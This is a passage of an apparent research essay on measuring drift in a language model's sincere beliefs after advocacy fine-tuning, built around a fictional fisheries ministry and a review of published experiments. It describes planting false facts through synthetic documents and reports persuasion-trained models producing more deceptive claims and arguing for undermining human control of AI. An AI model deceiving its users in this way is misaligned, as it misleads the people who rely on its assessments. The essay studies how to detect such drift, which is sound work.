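# Measuring drift in a language model's sincere beliefs after advocacy fine-tuning

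## What counts as a model's belief, and what advocacy training might change

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after a given text, and that writes by choosing one token after another. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, then train it to hold conversations and follow instructions. Anyone with access to the finished model can continue training it for their own purposes. For example, a government, company or campaign that wants a model to argue its case well might use advocacy fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on text or rewards that favour arguing for one side.

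When people ask a model for its honest opinion after advocacy training, its answers may differ from those it gave before. This difference is drift, and it has at least two possible sources. The training may have changed what the model treats as true, or it may have changed only what the model says.

A fictional case shows why such drift matters. The fisheries ministry of a small coastal state is in dispute with a neighbouring state over cod on an offshore bank that both claim. The ministry trains a model to argue in speeches, letters and replies to journalists that its boats worked the bank for a century before the neighbour's arrived, that the neighbour's trawlers caused most of the recent fall in the cod stock, and that an arbitration tribunal would award the ministry's side the larger share of the catch. The model does this well enough that the minister's office starts using it for confidential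 briefings too, asking whether the tribunal would really rule for the ministry and whether the cod would come back if the neighbour's boats left. If the model replies with the press line, the minister may turn down a good settlement. The ministry should probably keep a copy without the advocacy training for briefings if it can, but officials will be tempted to use the trained copy because it has been trained on the ministry's files.

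### What fine-tuning does

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe training as the gradual adjustment of these weights to reduce a loss, which is a measure of how badly the model is doing at its task. For text prediction the loss is

L = −Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it),

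summed over the training text. It is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. After each batch of examples an algorithm changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. Fine-tuning resumes this process with new examples, starting from the weights the model already has. (A popular economy, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of numbers that the program adds to them.) Nothing in the procedure separates weights that carry facts from weights that carry style. It changes whatever lowers the loss.

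The simplest form of advocacy training is imitation. The ministry collects questions and its press officers' replies, then trains the model to reproduce the replies. It may not need many examples. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin using three passes over 300 question-and-answer examples per figure.

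Alternatively, the ministry can reward the model for persuasive answers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the standard method for making chat models helpful. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more probable. A second model usually learns to predict the ratings and does some of the rating. The ministry would use the same method but ask its raters how convincing each answer is instead of how helpful. Because nobody writes the target answers, training can teach the model claims the ministry never made if raters find them convincing.

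A third option is to continue pretraining on partisan documents such as white papers, legal memoranda and opinion pieces. The closest well-studied method comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a model by training it on 40,000 machine-written documents, such as articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One planted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. These documents presented claims as facts and did not argue for a side, so they are only loosely comparable to a ministry's archive. The effect may depend a good deal on how openly partisan the archive is, because a white paper on ministry letterhead shows whose case it makes, whereas an unsigned background article presents the same claim as plain fact.

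Activations are the numbers a model computes each time it reads something, whereas its weights stay fixed once training ends. Each token starts as a list of numbers, typically thousands long, and each layer of the network revises that list using the surrounding text. The final list for the last token determines the model's prediction. When the model reads "the neighbour's trawlers caused the fall in the cod stock", its activations may carry information about whether the sentence is true, regardless of what the model then answers. A truth probe is a simple classifier meant to detect that information, trained to separate true statements from false ones by their activations.

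### A working definition of belief

A model's "belief" can mean what it treats as true in its answers, its work on tasks, its responses to challenges and its internal representations, without any claim about whether the model is conscious. On this definition, the ministry's model believes the claim about the trawlers to the extent that it affirms the claim in different wordings, relies on it when forecasting next year's stock, maintains it when someone objects, and has activations for it that resemble those for other statements it treats as true.

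The definition combines existing ones. Slocum and colleagues measure how deeply a model believes a planted fact by whether it uses the fact in related tasks, how well the belief withstands scrutiny, and how the model represents the fact internally. Sturgeon and colleagues call their own combination of probe scores and behaviour an "operational shorthand". Herrmann and Levinstein, who put most weight on the model's internals, set four standards for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right, and coherent, so that a claim and its negation are not both represented as true. It should also be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works across subjects as different as cod stocks and capital cities. Finally, the model should use it in producing its output.

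*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, a 2024 paper, uses a simpler definition. Following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, it counts a model as believing something if the model consistently says so when directly asked. This may be adequate for an ordinary model, but it is close to useless after advocacy training. A model trained to repeat the ministry's line would by definition believe it, so nobody could ask whether training had changed more than the model's answers.

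### Whether there is anything to measure

Some people think the word "belief" should not be applied to language models at all. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that terms such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Such warnings often rest on the argument that a model only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what training rewarded with how the trained system earns the reward. Evolution selected for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth because it helped them reproduce. Millière and Buckner call the same mistake the "redescription fallacy". Models may therefore track truth because it helps them predict well, but whether a given model does so has to be tested by experiment.

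*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a subtler objection, that carrying information is not the same as believing it. An encyclopedia carries the information that Paris is the capital of France but has no beliefs. On this view, a belief is a state that has truth as its standard of correctness, and it is unclear whether anything inside a model qualifies. That may well be right, but the ministry doesn't need to settle it. It needs to know whether a false claim about trawlers will affect the stock forecast, which depends on what the information does inside the model, whether or not it counts as a belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a term that sets the larger question aside. A system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer.

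A more serious worry for a tester is that there may be no stable pattern to find. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk 16 models out of five elementary facts without offering any evidence against them. They found lines of conversation that worked. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after first agreeing that friends should trust each other. Some newer models held out longer, but their resistance was never complete. The same kind of pressure could also change a model's answer about cod. The experiment shows that such conversations exist, but not that models lack settled views. A fairly simple remedy when measuring drift is to apply the same pressure to the model before and after training and count only the difference.

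The best evidence on the other side comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields, which were kidney-disease screening, a party game about finding a hidden werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they put 16 prompts to the model. Three asked how probable something was and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at stated odds. They then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's inferred degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision the assumed relation was

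logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z), with b > 0,

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and a and b are constants fitted for each prompt. This is a strict requirement, since a higher z must always make "yes" more likely. It nevertheless fitted the capable models well. With z inferred from one group of answers, the predictions put the other group in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Weaker models did less well, so a ministry that economises with a small model may find little coherent belief there to drift.

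In the best models Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. But these were general-purpose models, and advocacy training might distort stated probabilities, so the result doesn't show that asking for a probability is enough to measure an advocacy-trained model's beliefs.

A tester who relies on a probe instead of the model's answers faces a similar problem, because the probe may track something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe needs settled facts to learn from, and that settled facts share other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, and the accuracy of one kind of probe dropped from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that a probe may also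 pick up how widely people hold a belief, or what a person in the text would believe. Role-play makes probes less reliable still. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tried eight probes on models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and many failed to flag the falsehoods. In the ministry's case, training on thousands of documents blaming the trawlers makes that sentence more likely as text. A probe that responds to likelihood or coherence would then score it higher even if the model's working picture of the fishery had not changed.

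Each kind of evidence can mislead, but they tend to do so for different reasons. A habit of repeating the press line could explain a changed answer about the trawlers, but would not easily explain a changed forecast in a task that never mentions the dispute. Sturgeon and colleagues compared probes with behaviour claim by claim. Their historical characters defended a false claim about 7% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% when it was one above. The correlation was only 0.21, so neither measure can replace the other. Still, a stable pattern across several such measures is enough to decide whether to trust a briefing, and it does not require a theory of mind.

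### Four combinations

Advocacy training can change a model's belief, its report of that belief, both, or neither. Suppose that before training an official asked the model for its own assessment (neutral mode) of whether the neighbour's trawlers caused most of the fall in the stock. It answered, "Probably not. Warmer water explains more of it. I'd say 30%." In a separate task, it forecast that the stock would recover only a little if the neighbour's boats left.

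| After training | Answer to the direct question | Forecast if the boats leave |
|---|---|---|
| Belief unchanged, report unchanged | "Probably not. Warmer water matters more. About 30%." | Small recovery |
| Belief unchanged, report changed | "Yes, the trawlers are the main cause. About 80%." | Small recovery |
| Belief changed, report changed | "Yes, the trawlers are the main cause. About 80%." | Strong recovery |
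| Belief changed, report unchanged | "Probably not. Warmer water matters more. About 30%." | Strong recovery |

The forecast stands in for many kinds of indirect evidence, since no single task would be enough to establish a belief. Each direct answer appears twice in the table, so the answer alone can't show what the belief is. If the report changes but the belief doesn't, that is a reporting shift, and the minister might still recover the old assessment by asking in a better way. Better questions won't recover it after a belief shift, in which the belief itself has changed. The last row is the worst case for the ministry because a comparison of direct answers would find nothing wrong.

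Experiments have produced results resembling the middle two rows. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to imitate historical figures. The models fluently asserted the errors of their figures' age, but the probe scores of those errors rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. The models were still instructed to play the figures, so this was not quite neutral mode. In models that the same researchers trained on harmful medical advice, the probe scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the models defended false claims 56% of the time. Slocum and colleagues provide a partial example of the last row. Their model used a planted false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Real models won't always fit neatly into one row, and one model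 may fit different rows for different claims.

A gap between a model's answers and a probe's readings is evidence of a reporting shift only if it grew during the advocacy training. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found such gaps in ordinary models and traced many of them to probes being better calibrated on uncertain questions.

### Arguing a side on request

It is still not a fault for the ministry's model to argue the ministry's case when told to (advocate mode). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a first-person claim that something is true. An assertion is performative when both parties know it doesn't directly express the speaker's views. A persuasive essay written on request is performative, like a barrister's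 argument in court, so it is not a lie.

Drift is therefore the change in the model's neutral-mode answers from before training to after it. If the speeches become more one-sided but the neutral answer stays at 30%, the training has worked as intended. If the neutral answer moves to 80%, there is a drift of 50 percentage points to explain. In a case between these two, the word "ministry" in a briefing request might trigger the advocacy, so that the model is still performing but the minister takes its answer as sincere. The two sides then no longer both know that the answer is a performance, and the ministry is seeing a reporting shift even though the model's belief may be unchanged.

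Four kinds of measurement help distinguish these cases. Comparing answers from before and after training shows whether the model's neutral reports have changed, and on which claims. Consistency checks show whether the change also appears with other wordings, in practical tasks and in conversations where someone disputes the model's answer. Forecast scores compare the model's probabilities with what later happens. This matters because some drift may be learning, since the ministry's files could contain good catch records that the original model was never trained on. Probes look for changes in the activations that the answers do not show, and they are the only one of the four that does not depend on what the model writes.

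## What earlier experiments lead one to expect

Several groups have trained language models on state media, persuasive arguments or first-person opinions and reported what changed. Their results are hard to compare because they measured different things. Some measured persuasion, either by how far readers changed their minds or by how often the model tried to persuade them. Others measured the model's stated answers, and only a few tested what the model treats as true. A ministry that wants to know whether it can trust its model's briefings needs the last two kinds of evidence, but much of the existing evidence is about persuasion.

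### State media and stated answers

The published experiment closest to the ministry's plan is one of six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026). They investigated whether governments that control their press also influence language models through the training data. For this study, they continued the pretraining of copies of Llama-2-13b, an older open model from Meta. They trained one copy on news scripted by the Chinese state, another on other articles from state-controlled outlets, and a third on CulturaX, a general collection of web pages. They then put questions about China's leaders, institutions and politics to each copy and to a baseline that had gone through instruction tuning but no extra pretraining. They measured the share of questions on which the trained copy gave a more favourable answer than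 the baseline, so two equally favourable models would score 50%.

Surprisingly little text produced an effect. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer in roughly 80% of comparisons on Chinese-language questions about China. This is consistent with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose planted facts usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A ministry that has argued over cod for decades could easily have 6,400 documents in its archive. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* quotes an example from a copy trained on 64,000 documents. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the baseline called it "an autocratic country", while the trained copy called it "a democratic country" and cited the term "people's democracy".

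The 80% shows how often answers became more favourable, but says little about how far they moved. Suppose the trained copy's answer to each question is more favourable than the baseline's by an amount D, and D varies across questions in a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

share more favourable = Φ(μ / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 80% means that μ is about 0.84σ, which is a small number if σ is small. A model that became slightly warmer about everything could therefore score as high as one that reversed its view of the Chinese political system. A tester who compares pairs of answers should also ask for probabilities, because these show the size of a change.

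All three collections, including the general web pages, made the answers more favourable, although scripted news had the strongest effect. One likely reason is that CulturaX contains state media. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents (1.64%) to state-coordinated sources, and the share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. Extra training on Chinese text of any kind may also have changed how the model writes about China. Either way, a simple before-and-after comparison would have led one to attribute the whole change to the scripted news. To guard against this, the ministry can use a placebo model, which is a copy of the original that receives the same amount of training on text that argues for nothing. The ministry should first search the placebo text for its own press releases.

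The change also appeared in other languages. The researchers' companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, reports that the effects were largest in languages whose writing shares tokens with the training text, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. This hints that the model had learned wording as well as, or instead of, beliefs, because a model that treats a claim as true ought to affirm it about equally in every language it knows well. When Slocum and colleagues planted facts using only English text, their models affirmed them just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. But that was a larger and newer model, which probably connects its languages better, so the comparison is only suggestive. It would still be worth asking the ministry's questions in the neighbour's language as well as its own.

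Waight and colleagues measured stated answers. None of their six studies tested whether training changed the model's forecasts or its internal representations of the claims. Their audits of commercial models raise a separate problem. The ministry's original model may already be biased, in which case it would give the minister biased briefings even if fine-tuning caused little drift. Nine human raters compared answers in Chinese and English and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. These audits date from 2023 and 2024, but the problem has probably persisted. When Solomon Messing, one of the co-authors, repeated a related test on newer models, they completed distinctive state-media phrases at substantially higher rates.

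### Persuasion and the accuracy of arguments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 UK adults in which models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. They measured both persuasion and accuracy while the models were acting as advocates.

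The researchers tried two ways of making open Llama models more persuasive. One was to fine-tune the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. This made no clear difference to persuasion (0.26 percentage points), but the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points, perhaps because many of the conversations came from stronger models. The other used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the Llama model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

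The reward model chose among the Llama models' drafts without changing their weights, so it can't have given them new beliefs, yet their arguments became less accurate. Instructions alone had an even larger effect. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. So if the ministry's model makes more false claims in speeches after training, that is not by itself evidence of a belief shift. The errors may come from making more claims, since the prompt to use facts and evidence also more than doubled the number GPT-4o made per conversation. Falsehood didn't seem to make the arguments more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded no better.

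Training that does change the weights can have a similar result. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two texts, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training made the model more likely to write the winning one. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Their method is close to the reward-based training the ministry might use, except that simulated readers replace human raters.

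El and Zou's headline results are a 6.3% increase in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are margins in head-to-head contests before the simulated audience, so a 6.3% sales gain means that the trained model's pitch beat the original's about 56% of the time. The increases in deception are relative to low starting rates. Misleading sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, and false social media posts from 1.66% to 4.79%. The first two pairs of figures also combine results from different training runs. The Llama model with the 6.3% sales gain had only a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, while the 14.0% rise came from the variant, whose sales gain was 5.9%. In one case the trend reversed, and Llama's false social media posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%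 as its engagement rose.

On balance, the experiment supports the worry that rewarding persuasion encourages false claims, especially since the models had instructions to stay truthful. It also shows that small changes are hard to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need roughly 36,000 messages from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, but only about 500 for the rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou evaluated each task on 1,024 items. They measured persuasion and the truthfulness of the messages, so their results don't show whether the models had come to treat any of the false claims as true.

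The ministry might also want to know which stage of training to worry about, but persuasion studies are not much help. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured how far 835 Americans changed their views after reading texts on ten political issues. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with most of its tendency to refuse requests removed, and trained it first on conspiracy websites because it still refused to write persuasively. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments then increased its effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse, that choosing the more persuasive option helped and imitating persuasive arguments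 did not. The two groups used different starting models, data and formats, so the conflict is not very surprising.

Dalmiere and colleagues measured only readers' attitudes, so their results can't show whether the model had come to affirm conspiracy theories. The last stage changed the model's weights again, and a change that doesn't affect persuasiveness could still affect the model's neutral answers. The ministry should keep a copy of its model from each stage and test them all.

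### Arguing without an instruction to argue

A model trained for advocacy may start arguing when nobody has asked it to. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on truthful arguments about harmless topics. They took 1,294 arguments from an existing collection and removed 280 deceptive ones. They then ran conversations in which a simulated user doubted a claim and the model had no instruction to persuade. Another model judged whether the reply tried to convince the user of the claim.

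The share of replies that did so rose from 23% to 59% for conspiracy theories, from 59% to 72% for harmless matters of opinion, and from 25% to 33% for claims that would undermine human control of AI. It hardly changed for controversial topics such as abortion (78% before, 77% after). For plainly harmful claims, such as those in favor of kidnapping someone, it rose from 0% to 4%.

The model probably learned to take sides from the training arguments. It is very unlikely to have learned from them that conspiracy theories are true, because they avoided harmful topics. The original model usually gave balanced replies, whereas the trained one often took a firm position for or against a claim. It may also have learned to contradict the user, since every simulated user doubted the claim. Testing the model with users who already believe the conspiracy theory would help separate these explanations,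 because a model that had only learned to contradict users would then argue against the theory.

This experiment measured attempts at persuasion, so it is weak evidence about belief. It used one model, one dataset and one random seed, and it compared the trained model only with the untrained original, not with a placebo model. Still, the ministry could easily run into the same problem. Its model might answer a request for a briefing with something close to a speech, even if its view of the cod stock had not changed. The test should therefore score answers to neutral prompts for one-sidedness as well as for their conclusions, and it should include control questions that the advocacy gives no reason to answer differently. If the model has also become one-sided about school uniforms, the ministry's documents have probably taught it a habit of arguing.

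### Spread beyond the training questions

Training can also change a model's answers to questions that the training examples never raised. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained copies of ten open models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each copy's training set contained about 340 reactions, all expressing one of six beliefs about the self. The beliefs came in opposed pairs, such as being incapable and being capable. The researchers then gave every copy a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice.

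Their main analysis left out question types that resembled the training material and kept others, such as questions about what the speaker would do next or why an event had happened. The share of choices that matched the trained belief on the remaining questions rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from an average of 16.7%. If advocacy training works similarly, a model that has learned the ministry's replies about trawlers might also shift on quotas, rival scientists or the tribunal's fairness, even if the press officers never wrote about them.

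Two of this study's checks would be useful to the ministry. The first was to train placebo models on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events. In three models, placebo training alone raised choices of the "worthy" replies by 13.9 to 24.4 points, and training on "worthy" reactions added a further 5.0 to 16.7, so much of the apparent effect for that belief came from something other than the belief. The second check was to use opposed pairs, which the ministry could copy by training another model with the same recipe to argue the neighbour's case. Changes that appear in both models come from advocacy training in general, while changes in opposite directions depend on the side argued.

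Another check weakens the result somewhat. Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral opening, which removes any general increase in that reply's probability. In one Llama model, the shift fell from over 20 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. So training had mostly made certain sentences more probable whatever the situation. Fine-tuning might likewise make the ministry's claim about the trawlers a probable answer to almost any question about the sea.

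One behavioural result looks a lot like a reporting shift. On factual questions that both kinds of copy could answer correctly, copies that had learned "incapable" reactions answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" copies. When the researchers removed the "I don't know" option, the two kinds scored about equally well, so the knowledge was still there. The ministry's model could become similarly evasive about facts that weaken its case, such as evidence that warmer water explains the decline. A tester should count "don't know" answers separately and repeat those questions in a form that requires a choice.

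The shift shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size when Wu and colleagues changed or removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Testing the ministry's model with a single neutral prompt may therefore understate how far it has drifted. Wu and colleagues measured stated choices and behaviour, and they use "belief" to mean a pattern in these. The beliefs they studied were the model's beliefs about itself, which no catch records could contradict, so a belief about cod might be harder to instil.

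### Labels on the training text

Further experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that a letterhead, or a heading that marks a text as advocacy, will do little to protect the model's beliefs. They first varied how credible their false documents looked. It made almost no difference whether the people and institutions in them were real and well known, fictional or absent. They then warned at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In a longer version of the warning, they also pointed out which parts were false.

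The warnings reduced belief in the most absurd claims, such as a false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models could understand the warnings, since they easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when the researchers asked, but they still absorbed the plausible claims during training. The ministry's claim about the trawlers is plausible, so a disclaimer would probably not stop the model from absorbing it.

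Telling the model to pretend worked better than plain warnings. The researchers trained it on chats instead of documents, and each chat began with a system prompt that stated the facts were false and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the system prompt and asked questions normally, the model no longer affirmed the false facts. The same instruction at the top of documents prevented belief in only the most absurd facts, while the chat version prevented belief in all of them. The chat format alone was not enough, because plain warnings inside chats also failed for plausible facts.

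Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend directs the changes into a role-playing part of the model and leaves its ordinary truthful answers alone. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why telling the model what to do worked better than telling it what the text was. It also fits fairly well with the results of Wu and colleagues, who relabelled their training sentences as the thoughts of a person called Sam, as a record of the model's own thoughts, or as examples on a therapy worksheet. Even the least effective presentation kept 51 to 61% of the shift.

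Inoculation prompting uses a similar idea to limit unwanted side effects of training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers add to every training example a prompt that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the prompt out when people use the model. If this works, the model learns to show the trait only when the prompt asks for it. The ministry could begin each training example with an instruction to argue its case regardless of the evidence, and leave that instruction out of requests for briefings.

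With this method, unwanted traits can still appear under prompts that do not ask for them, and the model may learn the wanted traits less well. Dymkiewicz and colleagues got better results by setting aside a clean 5% of the training examples, which showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeated these examples to fill a quarter of the training and paired them with varied prompts that did not request the unwanted trait. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. Bad examples misplaced among the clean ones made the unwanted trait leak substantially more, while clean examples misplaced among the bad ones did little harm. In the ministry's case, the clean examples would be sober briefings, and one partisan text among them would probably do more damage than one fair text among the speeches.

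However, the unwanted traits in these experiments included sycophancy, writing in capitals and dangerous medical advice. The researchers scored how strongly replies showed each trait, which measures output rather than factual belief. Inoculation might stop the model from volunteering the ministry's position while its beliefs about the fishery still change. A tester should find out what prompts accompanied the training text, then ask the neutral questions with both ordinary prompts and prompts similar to those used in training. Testers should be most suspicious of plain documents with no instruction to pretend, because models have come to believe false claims from such documents despite explicit warnings.

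### Missing measurements

None of these studies applies all four kinds of measurement to a model trained for national advocacy. The table shows what each one covers.

| Study | Main outcome | Stated answers before and after | Consistency checks | Forecast scores | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | Stated answers | Yes | Other languages | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Stated choices and behaviour | Yes | Other question types, roles and tasks | No | Yes, but no truth probe |
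| Slocum and colleagues | Belief | Yes | Tasks, challenges and languages | No | Truth probes |
| Chang and colleagues | Attempts at persuasion | No | No | No | Steering only |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuasion and accuracy of claims | No | No | No | No |
| El and Zou | Persuasion and truthfulness of messages | No | No | No | No |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Persuasion | No | No | No | No |

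In the activations column, "steering" means adding a direction to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Wu and colleagues extracted directions from their trained models and added them to untrained ones, which reproduced 30 to 60% of the shift. This suggests that training changed something inside the model that carries the trained belief from one kind of question to another, but it does not show that the model represented the belief as true.

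Of the earlier studies, Slocum and colleagues' is closest to the ministry's needs in method, and Waight and colleagues' is closest in subject. None of the studies has an entry in the forecast column. Slocum and colleagues asked for rough numerical estimates that a planted false fact ought to affect, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, but they judged the estimates by whether they fitted that fact, and no later event could show whether the estimates were right. The ministry therefore has little evidence for guessing how far advocacy training would move its model's forecast of next year's cod stock, or whether the ministry's own catch records would improve that forecast.

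## Comparing stated answers before and after training

Because so little evidence has been published, the ministry will have to measure drift in its own model, and the easiest way to start is to compare the model's stated answers before and after training. A simple comparison can mislead, because almost any further training changes some answers, and earlier messages in a conversation can change them too. Most of the work is ruling out these other causes.

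### The models to train

Before any training, the ministry should save an exact copy of the original model's weights, its system prompt and the settings that control how it picks tokens. Recording the model's name from a company's website is not enough, since the company may change which model it offers under that name. Every other model in the comparison starts from the saved copy.

The advocate learns from the ministry's real training material. The placebo model's neutral text should match this material in number of examples, language, length and format, and both models should use the same training settings. The ministry's routine paperwork, such as harbour notices and licence instructions, would suit well because it shares the house style of the speeches. If the ministry rewards persuasive answers, the placebo needs a reward too, perhaps for clear grammar. For the opposite-side model,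 it is probably better to rewrite the ministry's examples to argue the reverse than to use the neighbour's real press releases, which would be the most realistic but may differ in tone and length.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on grammar. It used copies of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, and training text that amplified, weakened or reversed a preference for one sentence construction, plus a control text. The preference score rose by an average of 0.73 after the amplifying text, and fell by 0.43 after the weakening text and 0.29 after the reversing text. The control text changed it by 0.03. The ministry's advocate and opposite-side models may therefore not shift by equal amounts in opposite directions.

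That experiment repeated each kind of training with five random seeds, and the ministry also needs several runs of each model. The seed sets the order of the training examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added numbers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calls these repeat runs "the control condition" because they show how much results vary when the training method stays the same. It found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that such repeats are rare because they are expensive. Its own tests of cognitive biases used three seeds.

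The ministry estimates its noise floor, the drift that appears when only the seed differs, by comparing placebo runs. This floor may be slightly too low for the advocate, whose scores could vary more between seeds. In the grammar experiment, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.07 after the amplifying text and 0.03 after the control text.

### What neutral training can do

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) provides the best argument for including a placebo, meaning a model fine-tuned on neutral data. The Political Compass is an online quiz that uses agreement with 62 statements to calculate a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions. The neutral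 datasets included film reviews, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers. By varying the prompts and settings, the researchers collected 2,693 test results.

Across both scores and all four models, training on neutral text produced a statistically significant shift in 26 of 32 comparisons, about as often as training on political text (24 of 32). Training on mathematics problems moved Llama 3's economic score by 3.20 points, while training on political questions and answers moved it by 0.40.

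The content of training text does matter. Neutral and political data often moved the same model to different positions. Mistral's social score, for example, moved 2.10 points one way after neutral conversations and 0.54 points the other way after political ones. The political datasets were not advocacy, though. One consisted of news articles from the left, right and centre, so it favoured no particular direction. Waight and colleagues did train on text that favoured one side, and found that it had a stronger effect than general web pages.

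Some of the shifts may also be noise between runs, since Kamal and colleagues used one seed for nearly all their training. They trained three copies of each model on one dataset with different seeds, but they report only summary-quality scores for those copies, which give little evidence of whether political scores were stable.

### Five kinds of question

The questions should cover more than the claims in the speeches, because the pattern across different kinds of question helps to explain a change.

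| Kind of question | Example | What drift would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Claims argued in training | Did the neighbour's trawlers cause most of the fall in the cod stock? | The model has picked up the press line or the belief behind it |
| Implications of those claims | Would the stock recover within ten years if the neighbour's boats left? | The change reaches conclusions that no press officer wrote |
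| Untrained claims that favour the same side | Has the neighbour under-reported its herring catch? | The model has learned to favour the ministry in general |
| Unrelated facts | Is Reykjavik further north than Oslo? | Training has damaged the model's knowledge or changed how it answers |
| Value questions with no agreed answer | Should historic use count for more than present need when states share a fishery? | The model's expressed priorities have moved, though no fact can show it wrong |

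The ministry should make sure that the implications and untrained claims are absent from the training text. The unrelated facts would ideally cover fish and the sea as well as capital cities, because training may affect the model's answers about a subject without affecting its view of the dispute. For the same reason, a few value questions should have nothing to do with fishing.

Within each kind of question, "yes" should favour the ministry about half the time and the neighbour the other half. Otherwise, a model that has just become more inclined to say yes will seem to have shifted towards one side. The tester should finish the list before seeing any trained model's answers, because it is very easy to keep only the questions that give interesting results.

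Models answer some questions inconsistently even before fine-tuning. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested four models' positions on 300 subjective questions before having them debate. They asked each model every question five times, took its most common answer as its position, and repeated the test with paraphrases. They dropped any question that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

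Dropping the questions on which a model wavers made sense for their purpose, but a ministry should not do the same without thinking. Those questions are probably the easiest for training to move, so dropping them would make drift look smaller than it is. It would be better to keep them and report the results for steady and unsteady questions separately, classifying them using only the original model's answers.

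### Ways to ask

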